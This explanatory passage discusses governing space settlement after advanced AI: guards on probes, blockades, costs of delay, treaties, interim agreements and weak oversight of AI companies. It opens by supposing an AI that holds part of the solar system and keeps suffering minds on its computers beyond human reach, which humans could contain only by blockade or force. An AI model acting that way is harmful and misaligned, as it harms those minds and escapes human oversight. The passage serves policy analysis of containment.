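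Humans who owned the other 99% could enforce some rules without entering the AI's holding. While the AI remained inside the solar system, they could watch for launches from outside and block any probe that had no guard on board. This would contain racing and hostile probes. It would probably contain vacuum decay too, since the known ways of triggering it seem to need technology and resources far beyond a small share of one solar system. Humans could help minds suffering inside the AI's computers only with the AI's consent or by force.

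The blockade would have to hold from the start. If one probe left at 99% of light speed and a guard followed a year later at 99.5%, the guard would take about 200 years to catch up. Forethought warns that settlers could outrun or overpower a nightwatchman that arrived too late.

### What could people try now?

Delaying space settlement would put very little of the universe out of reach. The limit of the reachable universe is now about 17 billion light years away and shrinks by roughly one light year every year. Each year of delay would lose about one part in six billion of the reachable universe, and a thousand years would lose about one part in six million. But delay works only if everyone waits, because a settler who leaves early can claim stars that the others left alone.

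On 3 November 2026 President Trump issued a proclamation asserting America's right to develop and settle the solar system under US law (Dinner, 2026, *Trump declares 'American space superiority for all eternity' in election night proclamation*). A week later, Forethought's *Space, AI, and US Launch Dominance (with Avi Parrack and Tom Davidson)* (2026) discussed how SpaceX could give the United States around 99% of the world's launch capacity once its Starship rocket is flying, and whether the country could use that lead to lock rivals out of space. A country that locked its rivals out could enforce a rule that every probe must carry a guard, but it could also write the guard's rules to suit itself, and no other country could stop it.

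The 1967 Outer Space Treaty's ban on nuclear weapons in space is a useful precedent. The Regulatory Horizons Council's *RHC report on the future regulation of space technologies* describes the treaty as a mix of broad principles and important specific rules, such as this ban. The ban applies before any harm is done, because a country breaks it by putting a weapon in orbit, even if it never fires it.

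Governments could make new rules temporary to avoid locking them in too early. *What projects today could most improve a post-AGI world?* points to Intelsat, the American-led project that built the first global satellite communications network. Its members began with interim agreements, started negotiating permanent ones after five years and brought those into force four years later. Knowing that the first terms were temporary helped persuade other countries to join. *How to make the future better* suggests agreements that take effect only once a set condition is met, such as the space economy growing to 1% of the Earth's. Countries may find it easier to agree on how to share asteroids before they know which of them will get there first.

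On Earth, the nearest equivalent of a nightwatchman would be an inspector inside an AI company with the power to stop dangerous work. The commitment that company executives signed at the White House on 29 September 2026 provides for no such inspector. It leaves audits to the companies' own boards and names no public authority to receive reports or impose penalties, according to *The AI “owners” are in and out of control* (Görgen, 2026).

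The AI Futures Project recommends much more. It wants all AI research made public so that governments can see what companies are doing and enforce limits, and it wants the major powers to be able to destroy one another's computing capacity. A commenter objected that publishing everything cannot be undone, and recommended plans that people could amend later. The objection about irreversibility applies even more strongly to nightwatchmen.

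A comment under Forethought's proposal suggests that governments could raise people's resources tenfold, see what went wrong, and repeat the process, rather than giving each person a ten-billionth of the reachable universe at once. Going from today's average of about 2,500 watts per person to an equal share of the Sun's output would take roughly 13 such steps. Each step could reveal how owners get around caps, or whether auditors can find forbidden programs, while mistakes were still fairly easy to correct.

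Early rounds of the trial could use human inspectors and ordinary courts, and the trial would not require a superintelligence with provable limits, which does not exist yet. But signals take only hours to cross the part of the solar system that contains the planets, so even a successful trial would reveal little about how a guard would behave after a million years without contact.
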